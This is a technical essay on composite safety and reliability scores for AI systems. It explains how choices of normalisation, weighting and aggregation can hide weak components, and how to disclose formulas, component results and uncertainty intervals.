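# Disclosure practices for composite safety and reliability scores of AI systems

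## What composite scores are and how they suggest too much precision

A composite score is one number or grade computed from several separate measurements, called its components. For example, the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme has published since 1990, combines measures of income, health and schooling into one figure for each country. Composite scores are common. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a review that found more than 160 of them.

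Researchers, industry consortia and advocacy groups now build composite scores that rate how safe or reliable an AI system is, or how responsibly the company behind it acts. These scores are convenient, but they can look much more precise than the underlying measurements allow.

### Kinds of score

Some scores come from tests in which an AI system responds to a set of cases, a judge (a model, a program or a person) marks each response as a pass or a fail, and a formula combines the results. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of this kind, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs for chatbots.

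Other scores come from expert panels that review evidence about a company and grade its conduct, as in the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation. These grades describe the company and do not measure how any one of its systems behaves. They are also subject to human error, since graders may disagree with each other or may have seen only part of the evidence.

Users of a compliance score mainly care whether it falls above or below a pass mark. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) examines one such score, which combines accuracy, explainability and robustness. ("Compliance" here is the name of a statistical composite and implies no legal finding.) Earlier work had reported this score as a single number. The paper adds a range of plausible values and proposes three verdicts: pass if the whole range lies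 above the mark, fail if it lies below, and undecided if the range crosses the mark. In the paper's simulated example, the score is 0.808 and the range runs from 0.768 to 0.847. With a pass mark of 0.75, the score passes. With a mark of 0.80, the result is undecided because the range extends below the mark, even though the score itself is above it.

### Safety and reliability

Safety concerns the harm that follows when something goes wrong, while reliability concerns whether a system consistently behaves as expected. A system can easily have one without the other. A program that deletes the wrong folder every time someone asks it to tidy a disk is dangerous even though its behavior is repeatable. A program that recommends a different restaurant each evening is inconsistent, but it harms nobody.

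*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests 15 models as agents, meaning systems that act through software tools as well as answering questions. It divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (a limit on how severe the harm from failures can be). Its overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three. The paper leaves safety out of the score on purpose, because catastrophic failures are rare and an average would hide them.

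The arithmetic supports their claim. Their safety measure is one minus the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, which is at most 1. An agent that does the most severe damage in 1% of its tasks and breaks no rule in the rest scores 0.99. When that score is averaged with three other dimensions, the 1% is barely visible. Instead of relying on the average, they apply a separate hard constraint against any decline in safety.

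### How a maker builds a score

Suppose a tester runs two hypothetical systems, A and B, on four sets of 100 cases. The four sets test whether a system refuses harmful requests, gives the same result when the tester repeats a task (consistency), copes with rephrased instructions and faulty tools (robustness), and takes only the actions its user has authorised. For each system, the tester counts the passes in each set and averages the four counts.

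| | Refusing harmful requests | Consistency | Robustness | Keeping to authorised actions | Equal-weight mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98 | 96 | 94 | 60 | 87 |
| System B | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

A ranks first. Six steps lie behind that result, and each can introduce error. (The OECD handbook lists ten steps, which also cover checks on the finished score and its presentation.)

The maker first chooses the components, and so decides what "safe" or "reliable" will mean. The handbook advises starting from what one wants to measure, not from whatever data are available. If the components are poorly chosen, the score doesn't fully measure what it is named for. For instance, none of the four components above concerns privacy, so a system that leaks personal data could still score 100. More testing would not reveal the omission, because every test covers only the chosen components.

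Statisticians know best how to handle the errors that come from measurement. The 100 cases are a sample from an endless supply, and the system might score higher or lower on another 100. The system may also respond differently to the same prompt on a second try, and the judge makes mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues list the same sources of error for their own benchmark and think the judge's mistakes are the largest. If a measurement is missing, the score's maker has to drop the system or the component, or fill the gap with an estimate that has its own error.

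The next step is normalisation, which converts the components to a common scale. The components in the example happen to share one already, passes out of 100. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten scores 0.36, and one that fails every run scores a perfect 1, so readers should not treat the 0.36 as a pass rate.

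The conversion method can also create a gap. Under min-max, a common method, the maker subtracts the group's lowest value from each result and divides by the range, so the worst system gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the maker applies this to A and B alone, A gets 1, 1, 1 and 0, B gets 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their means on a 100-point scale become 75 and 25. A lead of one point has become a lead of fifty, although neither system's responses have changed. Two systems are too few for a sensible use of min-max, but the same thing happens more mildly in larger groups, where one extreme result widens the range and so changes the other systems' scores.

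A weight sets how much each component counts. Most makers use equal weights. According to the OECD handbook, weights are value judgements whichever method produces them, and this includes equal weights, even though they can look like the absence of a choice. *Beyond Hallucinations* (2025), which proposes a Composite Reliability Score for language models, gives one third each to calibration, robustness and uncertainty on the assumption that they contribute equally to reliability. Equal weights can also be unequal in effect. If two components fail on the same hard tasks, the score counts one weakness twice. A heading with more entries than another also gains influence, which is why Rabanser and colleagues average their two measures of the path an agent takes to its result before combining them with the rest.

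The aggregation rule is the formula that combines the weighted components. The example uses an arithmetic mean, which lets a good result on one component offset a bad result on another, a property called compensation. A's scores of 98, 96 and 94 make up for its 60 point for point, so one more refused request offsets exactly one more unauthorised action. The weights in a mean are therefore trade-off rates between components, although most people who set them are thinking of importance. A geometric mean limits compensation and a minimum prevents it, and both would rank B first.

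Last, the maker rounds the result or converts it to a grade. *Beyond Hallucinations* treats a score of 0.8 or more as fit for deployment with minimal supervision, a score between 0.6 and 0.8 as fit for use with human oversight, and anything lower as unsuitable for safety-critical settings. Models scoring 0.61 and 0.79 would therefore receive the same advice. A model scoring 0.81 would receive different advice from the one at 0.79, even though the measurements may not be precise enough to tell those two apart.

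### False precision

System A stepped outside its authorisation in 40 cases out of 100, and system B did so in 14. A reader who saw only their composite scores, 87 for A and 86 for B, would not learn this. The reader would probably conclude that A is slightly better, which is doubtful, that both are fairly good at everything, which is false, and that choosing A carries little risk. A buyer who plans to connect the system to a payment account would want to know the authorisation results before anything else.

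A score has false precision when it appears to separate systems more finely than its data and method allow. The term covers three faults that need different remedies.

A composite score can suggest too much precision by having too many digits. *CORTEX* (2025), a scheme for scoring the risk of AI vulnerabilities, assumes probability distributions for its inputs, draws 1,000 random samples for each vulnerability and reports the results to four decimal places. One vulnerability has a median score of 0.5112 and a standard deviation (the typical distance of a sample from the average) of 0.0130. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the international guide on stating measurement uncertainty, advises that two significant digits are usually enough for the uncertainty and that the result should be rounded to match. Here that gives 0.511 with an uncertainty of 0.013. The fourth decimal is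 mostly simulation noise, since another run of 1,000 samples would typically shift the median by about 0.0005. Rounding easily fixes this small problem, but it doesn't address the assumed distributions, which affect the result far more than the last digit does.

Another fault is to present a difference that is smaller than the error. Scores of 87 and 86 have no surplus digits, but they can still mislead a reader. The two means come from 348 passes for A and 344 for B, out of 400 cases each, a difference of four cases. If the judge wrongly passed five of A's responses, about one in eighty, and made no mistakes on B's, then B is really ahead. A different sample of cases could also put B ahead, even if the judge made no mistakes. The remedy is to estimate the error and compare it with the gap and, where the gap matters, to run more cases and check the judge.

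Testing more cases does not fix the remaining fault, which is that the score uses a single scale for things that have no common scale. If the tester ran a million cases of each kind and the pass rates stayed the same, the means would be precise to a small fraction of a point, but the claim that A is one point better than B would still depend on a decision to treat a refused request and an unauthorised action as cancelling out. That weighting is not a fact about either system, and a hospital and a games company could reasonably choose different ones. The single figure does not show them that someone has already made the choice.

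### The case for a single score

A single score can still be useful to people who have to make a yes-or-no decision. A procurement officer has to buy a system or not, and an official has to permit a use or refuse it. They may not have the time or training to read twelve tables of results. Ghosh and colleagues say they gave their benchmark a top-level grade for nontechnical users with questions like "Should I buy this system?". At the benchmark's launch, MLCommons president Peter Mattson said he wanted grades that "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks*.

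The OECD handbook adds that a composite can show progress over time, draw public attention and help hold those it rates to account. A stronger argument seems to be that somebody will combine the components anyway. A buyer who picks a system after looking at four results has weighted them, perhaps by giving the most weight to whichever came first on the page. A published formula at least lets other people see the weighting and object to it.

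The handbook also describes the view of opponents of aggregation, who would stop at a well-chosen set of separate indicators because they regard the weighting as arbitrary. It does not settle the dispute, but says that a composite can be valid without an objective way to set weights, provided that the whole process is transparent. In a later publication that uses such indexes, the OECD conceded that users easily and often misinterpret them when it is unclear how their makers produced them. Transparency is also hard to achieve because the readers who most need a single number are the least equipped to work through a formula. It therefore matters what the maker discloses and what question a reader can settle with that information.

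Five disclosures bear on this:

- The formula, meaning the components, normalisation, weights, aggregation rule and any cut-offs, lets a reader answer: how did these measurements become this number, and what would other reasonable choices have given?
- Version identifiers, labels that fix exactly which system, test set, judge, test software and formula produced the score, let a reader answer: is this the product on offer today, and can I compare its score with last year's?
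- A calibration sample, a set of cases with trusted labels that the maker uses to measure and correct the judge's errors, lets a reader answer: how often was the judge wrong, and in whose favour?
- An uncertainty interval, a range of values for the score that fits the data given stated sources of error and a stated confidence level, lets a reader answer: is the gap between these systems larger than the error?
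- Component-level results, the separate figures from before anyone combined them, let a reader answer: which weakness is the average covering up? For System A, that is the 60.

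## Theory: what may be added up and what an average hides

What the numbers stand for determines whether it makes sense to average 98 correct refusals with 60 authorised actions. Psychologists argued about this kind of question long before anyone scored an AI system. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to decide whether human sensation could be measured, and its 19 members were still divided when it delivered its final report in 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, and that the kind determines which calculations make sense.

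### Scale types

Stevens sorted scales by how freely one can change the numbers without losing what they record. Such a change is a permissible transformation.

| Scale | What the numbers record | Permissible transformation | Suitable average | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Identity | Any one-to-one relabelling | None (only the most common value) | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Median | Hardness of minerals |
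| Interval | Order and size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Arithmetic mean | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | All of these, and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Arithmetic or geometric mean | Length |

*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses the example of length, which can be measured equally well in inches or centimetres. A conclusion that held in inches but failed in centimetres would reflect the choice of unit. Stevens therefore wanted researchers to use only statistics whose meaning stays the same under every permissible transformation.

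Letter grades are ordinal, which means that they rank performance without measuring how far apart the grades are. Suppose a panel grades two companies in three areas. The first company gets A, C and D, and the second gets C three times. The usual conversion (A = 4, B = 3, C = 2, D = 1) gives the first company an average of 2.33 and the second 2.00. But the panel could equally have used 4, 3.5, 3 and 1, which keep the grades in the same order. The first company would then average 2.67 and the second 3.00, so their order would reverse without a change to any grade. The usual conversion assumes that the step from D to C is as large as the step from B to A. That assumption may well be wrong if a D means that a company has no safety plan and a C means that it has a weak one.

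Current AI ratings make the same assumption. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which sets out an index of AI systems and their producers, converts ordinal ratings of 0, 1 and 2 to 0, 0.5 and 1 before averaging them. Two middle ratings therefore have the same average as one top and one bottom rating. Their average would be higher if a middle rating were worth 0.6, and lower if it were worth 0.4.

Stevens admitted that averages of ordinal data often lead to useful results, and he did not want to outlaw them. He said they are wrong only to the extent that the steps between ranks are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) collect other people's objections to his whole approach in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Frederic Lord imagined a professor who sells football shirt numbers and faces a complaint that the first-year students got low ones. A statistician averages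 the numbers, although they are only labels, and the average helps to answer the complaint. Louis Guttman argued that an analyst should consider how serious each kind of error is and choose the calculation accordingly. Velleman and Wilkinson conclude that banning statistics by scale type does not work in practice.

The critics have a good case against a ban, but it gives weaker support to publishing a ranking that another, equally defensible conversion would reverse. The publisher can check for this. If one company does at least as well as another in every area and better in some, every order-preserving conversion ranks it higher. Otherwise, the publisher should try several conversions to see whether the ranking changes.

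Velleman and Wilkinson point out that percentages fit none of the four scale types well, because they have a limit at each end. This applies to pass rates, even though they look safer than grades because they are counts. A rise from 98% to 99% halves the failures, while a rise from 60% to 61% removes one failure in forty. The two rises are equal for a user who cares about the number of failures in 100 tasks, but very unequal for one who cares how long the system runs between failures, because the first lengthens the average run from 50 tasks to 100 and the second from 2.5 to about 2.6.

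A maker who distrusts the component scores could use only the order of the systems on each component, but majority comparisons based on those orders can form a cycle. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) treats each metric as a voter and applies this to MMLU, a question set with 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics (accuracy, speed and brevity), Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities. A search across sets of three metrics found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

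Averaging the ranks avoids cycles but makes the result depend on which other models are present. In a history subject, adding Llama-2 swapped the places of Claude-3-Opus and GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed. Similar swaps occurred in 44 subjects. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 explains both problems. With three or more systems, no rule based only on rank orders can always produce a coherent ranking, place one system above another when every metric does, keep the order of two systems independent of the others, and prevent any single metric from determining the outcome alone.

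The theorem covers every possible pattern of rankings, but real metrics often follow simpler ones. If the models can be placed along a line so that each metric has a single peak and ranks models lower the further they are from it, majority voting gives a coherent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in all subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried, or about 41%. A maker can therefore test whether the metrics support a single ranking before publishing one.

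### Normalisation as a hidden choice of weights

Makers of composite scores who keep the numerical results often apply min-max normalisation to them. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for data science agents, applies it within each test setting. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies it across all the models it tests, then bases half of the score on general benchmarks and half on specialised ones.

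Because min-max normalisation divides each component by its range, a component with weight w and range r adds w/r to the score for each raw point. In the running example, systems A and B differ by 12 points on refusals, 10 on consistency, 8 on robustness and 26 on authorised actions. If the maker normalises over these two systems and gives each component a weight of 25%, the shares per raw point become 24% for refusals, 29% for consistency, 36% for robustness and 11% for authorised actions. The share for authorised actions falls by more than half because the systems differ most on that component.

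Leaving results unnormalised also affects the ranking, because the component with the widest spread has the most influence on it. Reynolds (2026) notes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that components with different variances and correlations contribute unequally to a total even when their weights are equal. Normalising against limits fixed in advance at least stops one system's score from depending on the others in the group. The index in *Measuring What Matters* freezes the reference value for its counts within each version for this reason. Even so, Reynolds adds, putting two scores on a scale from 0 to 1 does not show that a rise of 0.05 is the same amount of improvement in both.

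### Construct validity

The construct is the attribute that a maker wants to measure, and a score has construct validity to the extent that it tracks that attribute. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists the kinds of evidence that bear on this. Content validity is the extent to which the tests cover the whole construct, not just the part that is easy to test. Criterion validity is the extent to which the score correlates with an outside sign of the construct, such as the rate of incidents in use for a safety score. Convergent evidence is agreement with measures of related things, and discriminant evidence is a lack of agreement with measures of unrelated things.

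AI safety scores fall short on several of these points. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed use single, isolated exchanges with a model, which is not how people use AI in settings where safety matters. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A safety score that mostly rises and falls with capability may be measuring capability rather than safety.

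Reynolds follows educational researchers in holding that a test is valid only for a particular interpretation or use. The same result might support "this system refuses requests of this kind" but not "this system is safe to use in a hospital". Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) say in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Average accuracy on a benchmark does not supply these.

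The meaning of an average depends on how its components relate to what the score is meant to measure. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) contrasts two models. In a reflective model, one underlying property causes all the results, as the temperature of a room causes the readings on five thermometers. Each reading is the true temperature plus an error. The average estimates the temperature, and if the errors are independent and similar in size, averaging n readings divides the typical error by the square root of n. The readings should agree closely, and losing one thermometer matters little.

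In a formative model, the components together define what is being measured, as rent, food and transport define a cost-of-living index. They need not move together, and dropping rent would change what the index measures. The average gets its meaning entirely from the list of components and their weights and does not estimate a hidden true value, so checking that the list is complete is mandatory.

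Several rewordings of one harmful request are close to the thermometer case, but the four components of the running example are much more like the household costs. A's 60 on authorised actions is information about A that averaging removes, not a bad reading for the other three scores to correct. If A's true pass rate were near 87, a score from 100 cases would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, and 60 would be about eight standard errors too low. The test set was not unusually hard either, since B scored 86 on it.

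*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) makes a similar point about HELM Safety, which combines five benchmarks into one normalised mean that people commonly read as a measure of safety. Safety decisions often depend on claims about one component, which the overall score cannot support. The paper looks for a narrower construct, a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, because a single dataset might plausibly measure it.

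### Compensation in the running example

Different rules give different verdicts on A (98, 96, 94 and 60) and B (86 on everything).

| Rule | System A | System B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 87 | 86 | A |
| Arithmetic mean, 28% on authorised actions | 85.9 | 86 | B |
| Geometric mean of passes | 85.3 | 86 | B |
| Geometric mean of failures (lower is better) | 6.6 | 14 | A |
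| Minimum | 60 | 86 | B |

A's three good results average 96, so if authorised actions have weight w and the other three share the rest equally, A's mean is 96 − 36w. This falls below 86 once w exceeds 0.278. The ranking therefore changes between a weight of 25% and one of 28%, and few people who set weights could justify choosing one over the other.

The geometric mean of four numbers is the fourth root of their product. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which rates how efficiently organisations use AI, offers it alongside the arithmetic mean because a result near zero pulls the product towards zero. It suggests comparing the two means, since a large gap shows that a good average depends on strong components offsetting a weak one. But the geometric mean gives only modest protection against weak results that are far from zero. If A had passed 62 authorisation cases instead of 60, its geometric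 mean would be just over 86, and it would lead B again despite its 38 unauthorised actions.

The geometric mean also needs a real zero, and a pass rate has two possible ones, no passes and no failures. If the maker counts failures, so that lower is better, the geometric mean favours A, because A's very low failure counts on three components pull the product down. The arithmetic mean gives the same order either way. Min-max scaling adds an artificial zero by giving the worst system 0 on each component, which makes that system's product 0 as well. *The Token Efficiency Index* replaces such zeros with one billionth. With the min-max scores of A and B, this replacement puts A ahead, because A has one near-zero and B has three, even though the maker would have chosen the geometric mean to penalise A's weakness.

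### The masking proposition

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proves that no choice of weights guarantees that the system with the higher mean does at least as well on a critical component. The result holds for any weighted arithmetic mean of two or more components, each between 0 and 1, with positive weights that sum to 1, whichever component is named as critical. The paper is theoretical and tests no system.

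To prove this, let w be the weight of the critical component, which is less than 1 because the other weights are positive. Give X a score of 0 on the critical component and 1 on everything else, so that its mean is 1 − w. Give Y a score of b on every component, where 0 < b < 1 − w. Y's mean is b, so X has the higher mean even though it scores 0 on the critical component and Y scores b.

If the component on which X scores zero has a weight of 25%, X scores 0.75 overall and beats a system that scores 0.74 on every component. Even with a weight of 90%, X scores 0.10 and beats one that scores 0.09 throughout. A geometric mean would give X zero, but it can still hide a less severe weakness. A system with scores of 100, 100, 100 and 60 has a geometric mean of 88 and beats B.

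The proposition shows that masking can happen, but not how often. Masking should be rarer where components rise and fall together. According to Lonkar, a composite score may still be used to rank systems that have already met a safety constraint, but it cannot be used to certify that they meet it.

A mean does set a lower bound on each component. If the score is S and the critical component has weight w, that component is at least 1 − (1 − S)/w. For a score of 0.87 and a weight of 0.25, the bound is 0.48, so a reader who knew the formula and saw only A's 87 could rule out a pass rate below 48 on authorised actions, and nothing more. To guarantee at least 95 on one of four equally weighted components, the mean would have to reach 98.75, or 99.75 with twenty components.

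### How Rabanser and colleagues build a reliability score

Rabanser and colleagues' agent reliability score is a useful test of these ideas because they publish every formula. They run each task five times and compute twelve metrics, each between 0 and 1. The last column follows from their formulas.

| Dimension | Metric | Formula | Share of overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs | 1/9 |
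| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − mean Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between distributions) over pairs of runs | 1/18 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − mean edit distance over pairs of runs, divided by the longer run's length | 1/18 |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−c), where c is the mean of standard deviation ÷ mean for cost, time and similar quantities | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 1/9 |
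| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces | 1/9 |
| Robustness | Prompts | The same ratio with reworded instructions | 1/9 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − mean gap between confidence and accuracy, over groups of tasks with similar confidence, weighted by group size | 0 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0 |
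| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − mean of (confidence − outcome)² | 1/3 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0 |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 − mean severity over tasks with a violation | 0 |

The consistency score gives equal weight to outcome, actions and resources. Robustness is the mean of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score alone, because that score reflects both calibration and discrimination. The safety score combines its two metrics, compliance and harm severity, as 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity).

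The overall score is a plain average of three dimensions, so the Brier score alone makes up a third of it. A score of zero also means different things on different metrics. An agent that reports 50% confidence on every task gives its user no information about which tasks it will get right, yet it gets 0.75 on the Brier score. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs on every task is as unpredictable as a coin toss, and it gets about 0 on outcome consistency. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics and aggregation is subjective, and they advise practitioners to look at the metrics that matter for their own use.

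The masking proposition supports Rabanser and colleagues' decision to keep safety out of the mean, where good results elsewhere could hide rare catastrophes. But many users want one ranking, and those who sort agents by the overall score give safety a weight of zero. They would miss any decline in safety, as well as the improvement that Rabanser and colleagues found in recent models, which broke fewer rules. The researchers' separate constraint against any decline in safety works for comparing a new version of an agent with an old one, but it sets no minimum for an unfamiliar agent.

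Rabanser and colleagues' safety score is also an average. It counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1, which treats ordinal labels as amounts. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks scores 0.99, as does an agent with high-severity violations in 1%. Keeping safety separate prevents consistency from offsetting harm, but within the safety score, having fewer low-severity violations can still offset high-severity ones. To tell such agents apart, a reader needs the number of violations at each severity level, which they report for their customer-service tasks.

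A single ranking is compatible with their reason for separating safety. Whoever produces the ranking can first exclude agents that exceed a stated limit on severe violations, then rank the rest. Users still get one list, but someone has to choose and justify the limit.

### Minimum rules, caps and gates

A minimum rule scores a system by its worst component, so a score of 86 means that every component scored at least 86. The rule ignores all other results. It also assumes that levels are comparable across components, since otherwise the hardest test always sets the score. Chance variation in testing also pushes the score down. If a system's true pass rate is 86% on each of four components and the tester runs 100 cases of each, the lowest observed rate will average about 82%. With ten components it will average about 81%, so adding components lowers the expected score even if the system performs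 just as well on them.

A cap keeps the average but limits it when a critical component is poor. Suppose the score cannot exceed 70 if a system passes fewer than 80 authorisation cases. A falls from 87 to 70, and B stays at 86. A cap is easy to explain, but it makes the score jump at the threshold. A would still score 70 if it passed 79 cases, but 92 if it passed 80. Unless the maker marks capped scores, a reader also cannot tell whether a 70 belongs to a mediocre system or to a good one with a serious fault.

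A pass-fail gate applies the limit before any ranking. In Lonkar's version, a system is eligible only if its overall score reaches a minimum and, for each type of critical error, the upper confidence bound on the error rate is below a set maximum. The true rate probably does not exceed this bound. Of the three rules, only this one applies the limit directly, and it needs the most data. With no errors in 100 independent cases, the 95% upper bound is about 3%. To show a rate below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 2,995 error-free cases, and more if the cases resemble each other or there are several gates.

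Gates also leave some systems undecided. With a limit of 20% on unauthorised actions, A clearly fails. B's observed rate is 14%, but its upper bound is about 21%, so B has not passed. Reynolds constructs a similar example about legal memos, in which 2 defects in 200 give an upper bound of 3.11% against a limit of 3%, and records the result as unresolved. That seems better than treating it as a pass, although buyers who need an answer will not like it.

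### Disclosures that follow from the theory

The maker has to publish the formula because defensible rules rank A and B differently. It also has to publish the upper and lower limits used for normalisation, and the group of systems that set them, because these change the real weights.

Component results are necessary because a mean guarantees so little about any one component, but they are also averages and can hide information in the same way. If half of the items in a test improve by 0.20 and half get worse by 0.20, the mean stays the same even though every item has changed. Reynolds reports data from a study that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Over 32 comparisons, the median net change was under one percentage point, but the median size of the change per item was nearly seven. A serious failure that occurs both before and after the text is added affects neither figure. Where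 raw results are too sensitive to publish, Reynolds suggests giving auditors controlled access to them.

An uncertainty interval cannot replace these disclosures, because it covers errors in the numbers that go into a formula but not the choice of formula. If the panel that assigns the letter grades never made a mistake, the intervals around 2.33 and 2.00 would have no width, yet the first company would lead under one conversion and trail under the other. The maker could run a sensitivity analysis by recomputing the averages under several conversions and publishing the spread. Here, that would show that the grades do not determine which company is better.

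## Resampling and simulation: how wide the uncertainty interval should be

If a tester repeated a measurement many times and computed a 95% uncertainty interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. Statisticians call the share that actually do the interval's coverage. The tester could repeat the measurement by giving the system the same cases again, writing new cases, or giving the old responses to a different judge, and the results would vary by a different amount with each method. Readers can't interpret an interval unless the tester says which of these sources of variation it accounts for.

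### Sources of error

| Source | What would differ on a repeat | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | The cases, drawn again from the same kind | More items |
| Variation between runs | The system's answers to the same cases | More runs per item |
| Judge error | The verdicts on the same answers | More judges, and checks against trusted labels |
| Choices of method | The prompt wording, test software or formula | Repeating the test under several choices |

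An interval that leaves out one of these sources is too narrow, and more data can make the problem worse. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers. Three judge models scored the answers under five prompt wordings, and Messing treated the average across all judges and wordings as the true value. Intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 matches. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of them contained the true value, because the extra matches had narrowed the intervals around the results from that one judge and wording.

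Messing also examined safety verdicts, using 141 responses that four chatbots gave to 36 demonstration prompts from AILuminate. Differences between the three judges, including their disagreements over particular responses and prompt wordings, made up 73% of the variance of the average score. In this application and one on political text, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so an honest interval would be two to three times as wide. The sample is small, and three judges say little about judges in general. AILuminate has also used a single purpose-trained evaluator since version 1.2, so the 73% does not carry over to its current grades. (MLCommons, which runs the benchmark, paid Messing's salary for this work.)

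Averaging over several judges reduces the error from their disagreements but leaves any mistake they share, which only trusted labels can reveal. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that AI evaluations commonly give no uncertainty interval or compute one from judges' raw verdicts as if the verdicts were correct.

Some published intervals account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on 89 command-line tasks, such intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of test software, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. OpenAI acknowledges in its system cards that resampling only the attempts at each problem "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". Messing advises readers to treat such intervals as lower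 bounds on the uncertainty.

### A fixed test or the wider population

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 from the American standards agency NIST. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the particular items in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar items the test could have included.

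The two need different intervals because only generalized accuracy depends on which items the tester happened to draw. Suppose a system has some probability x of passing each item, and x varies from item to item. With N items and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is:

Var(x)/N + E[x(1 − x)]/(NK)

The left-hand term comes from the choice of items, and the right-hand term from variation between runs. For benchmark accuracy, only the right-hand term counts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) works through a case in which x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that Var(x) is 1/12 and E[x(1 − x)] is 1/6. With 100 items, this gives the following 95% margins, in percentage points.

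| Runs per item | Benchmark accuracy | Generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±8.0 | ±9.8 |
| 10 | ±2.5 | ±6.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | ±5.7 |

With enough reruns, a tester could therefore report a score with almost no error and still be nearly six points away from how the system performs on similar items. The narrow interval is right if only the test items matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. Safety scores are rarely like this, because users will not use only the tester's prompts.

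Keller and colleagues analysed 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, some pairs of models can differ reliably in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The most common method for estimating uncertainty divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. This gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

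They also fitted generalized linear mixed models, which jointly estimate each system's ability and each item's difficulty, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. These models produced similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions about the items, which the method offers some ways to check.

Mixed models can also show where the error comes from. The tested language models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies. Their results varied more between questions on the tables task, and more between repeated runs of the same question on the fallacies task. A tester who wanted a more precise score would therefore gain relatively more from adding questions about tables and from repeating the questions about fallacies, which the averages alone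 would not show.

### Intervals for systems A and B

Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2025), in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, set out the variance of a weighted mean. If component j has result Yⱼ and weight wⱼ, the variance of the score S is:

Var(S) = Σ wⱼ² Var(Yⱼ) + 2 Σ wⱼwₖ Cov(Yⱼ, Yₖ)

where the last sum runs over all pairs of components. In the running example, the four components use separate sets of cases, so the tester can take their errors as independent and drop the last sum. A pass rate of P out of 100 has a variance of P(100 − P)/100 in squared points. For A, this gives 1.96, 3.84, 5.64 and 24, which add up to 35.44. Each weight is a quarter, so the variance of A's score is 35.44/16, or 2.2. Its standard error is the square root, 1.49, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 2.9 points.

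For B, each component has a variance of 12.04, so the margin is 3.4 points. The variance of the difference between two independent scores is the sum of their variances, so the margin on the difference is the square root of 2.9² + 3.4², or 4.5 points.

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| A's score | 87 | ±2.9 |
| B's score | 86 | ±3.4 |
| A's lead, with separate cases for each system | 1 | ±4.5 |
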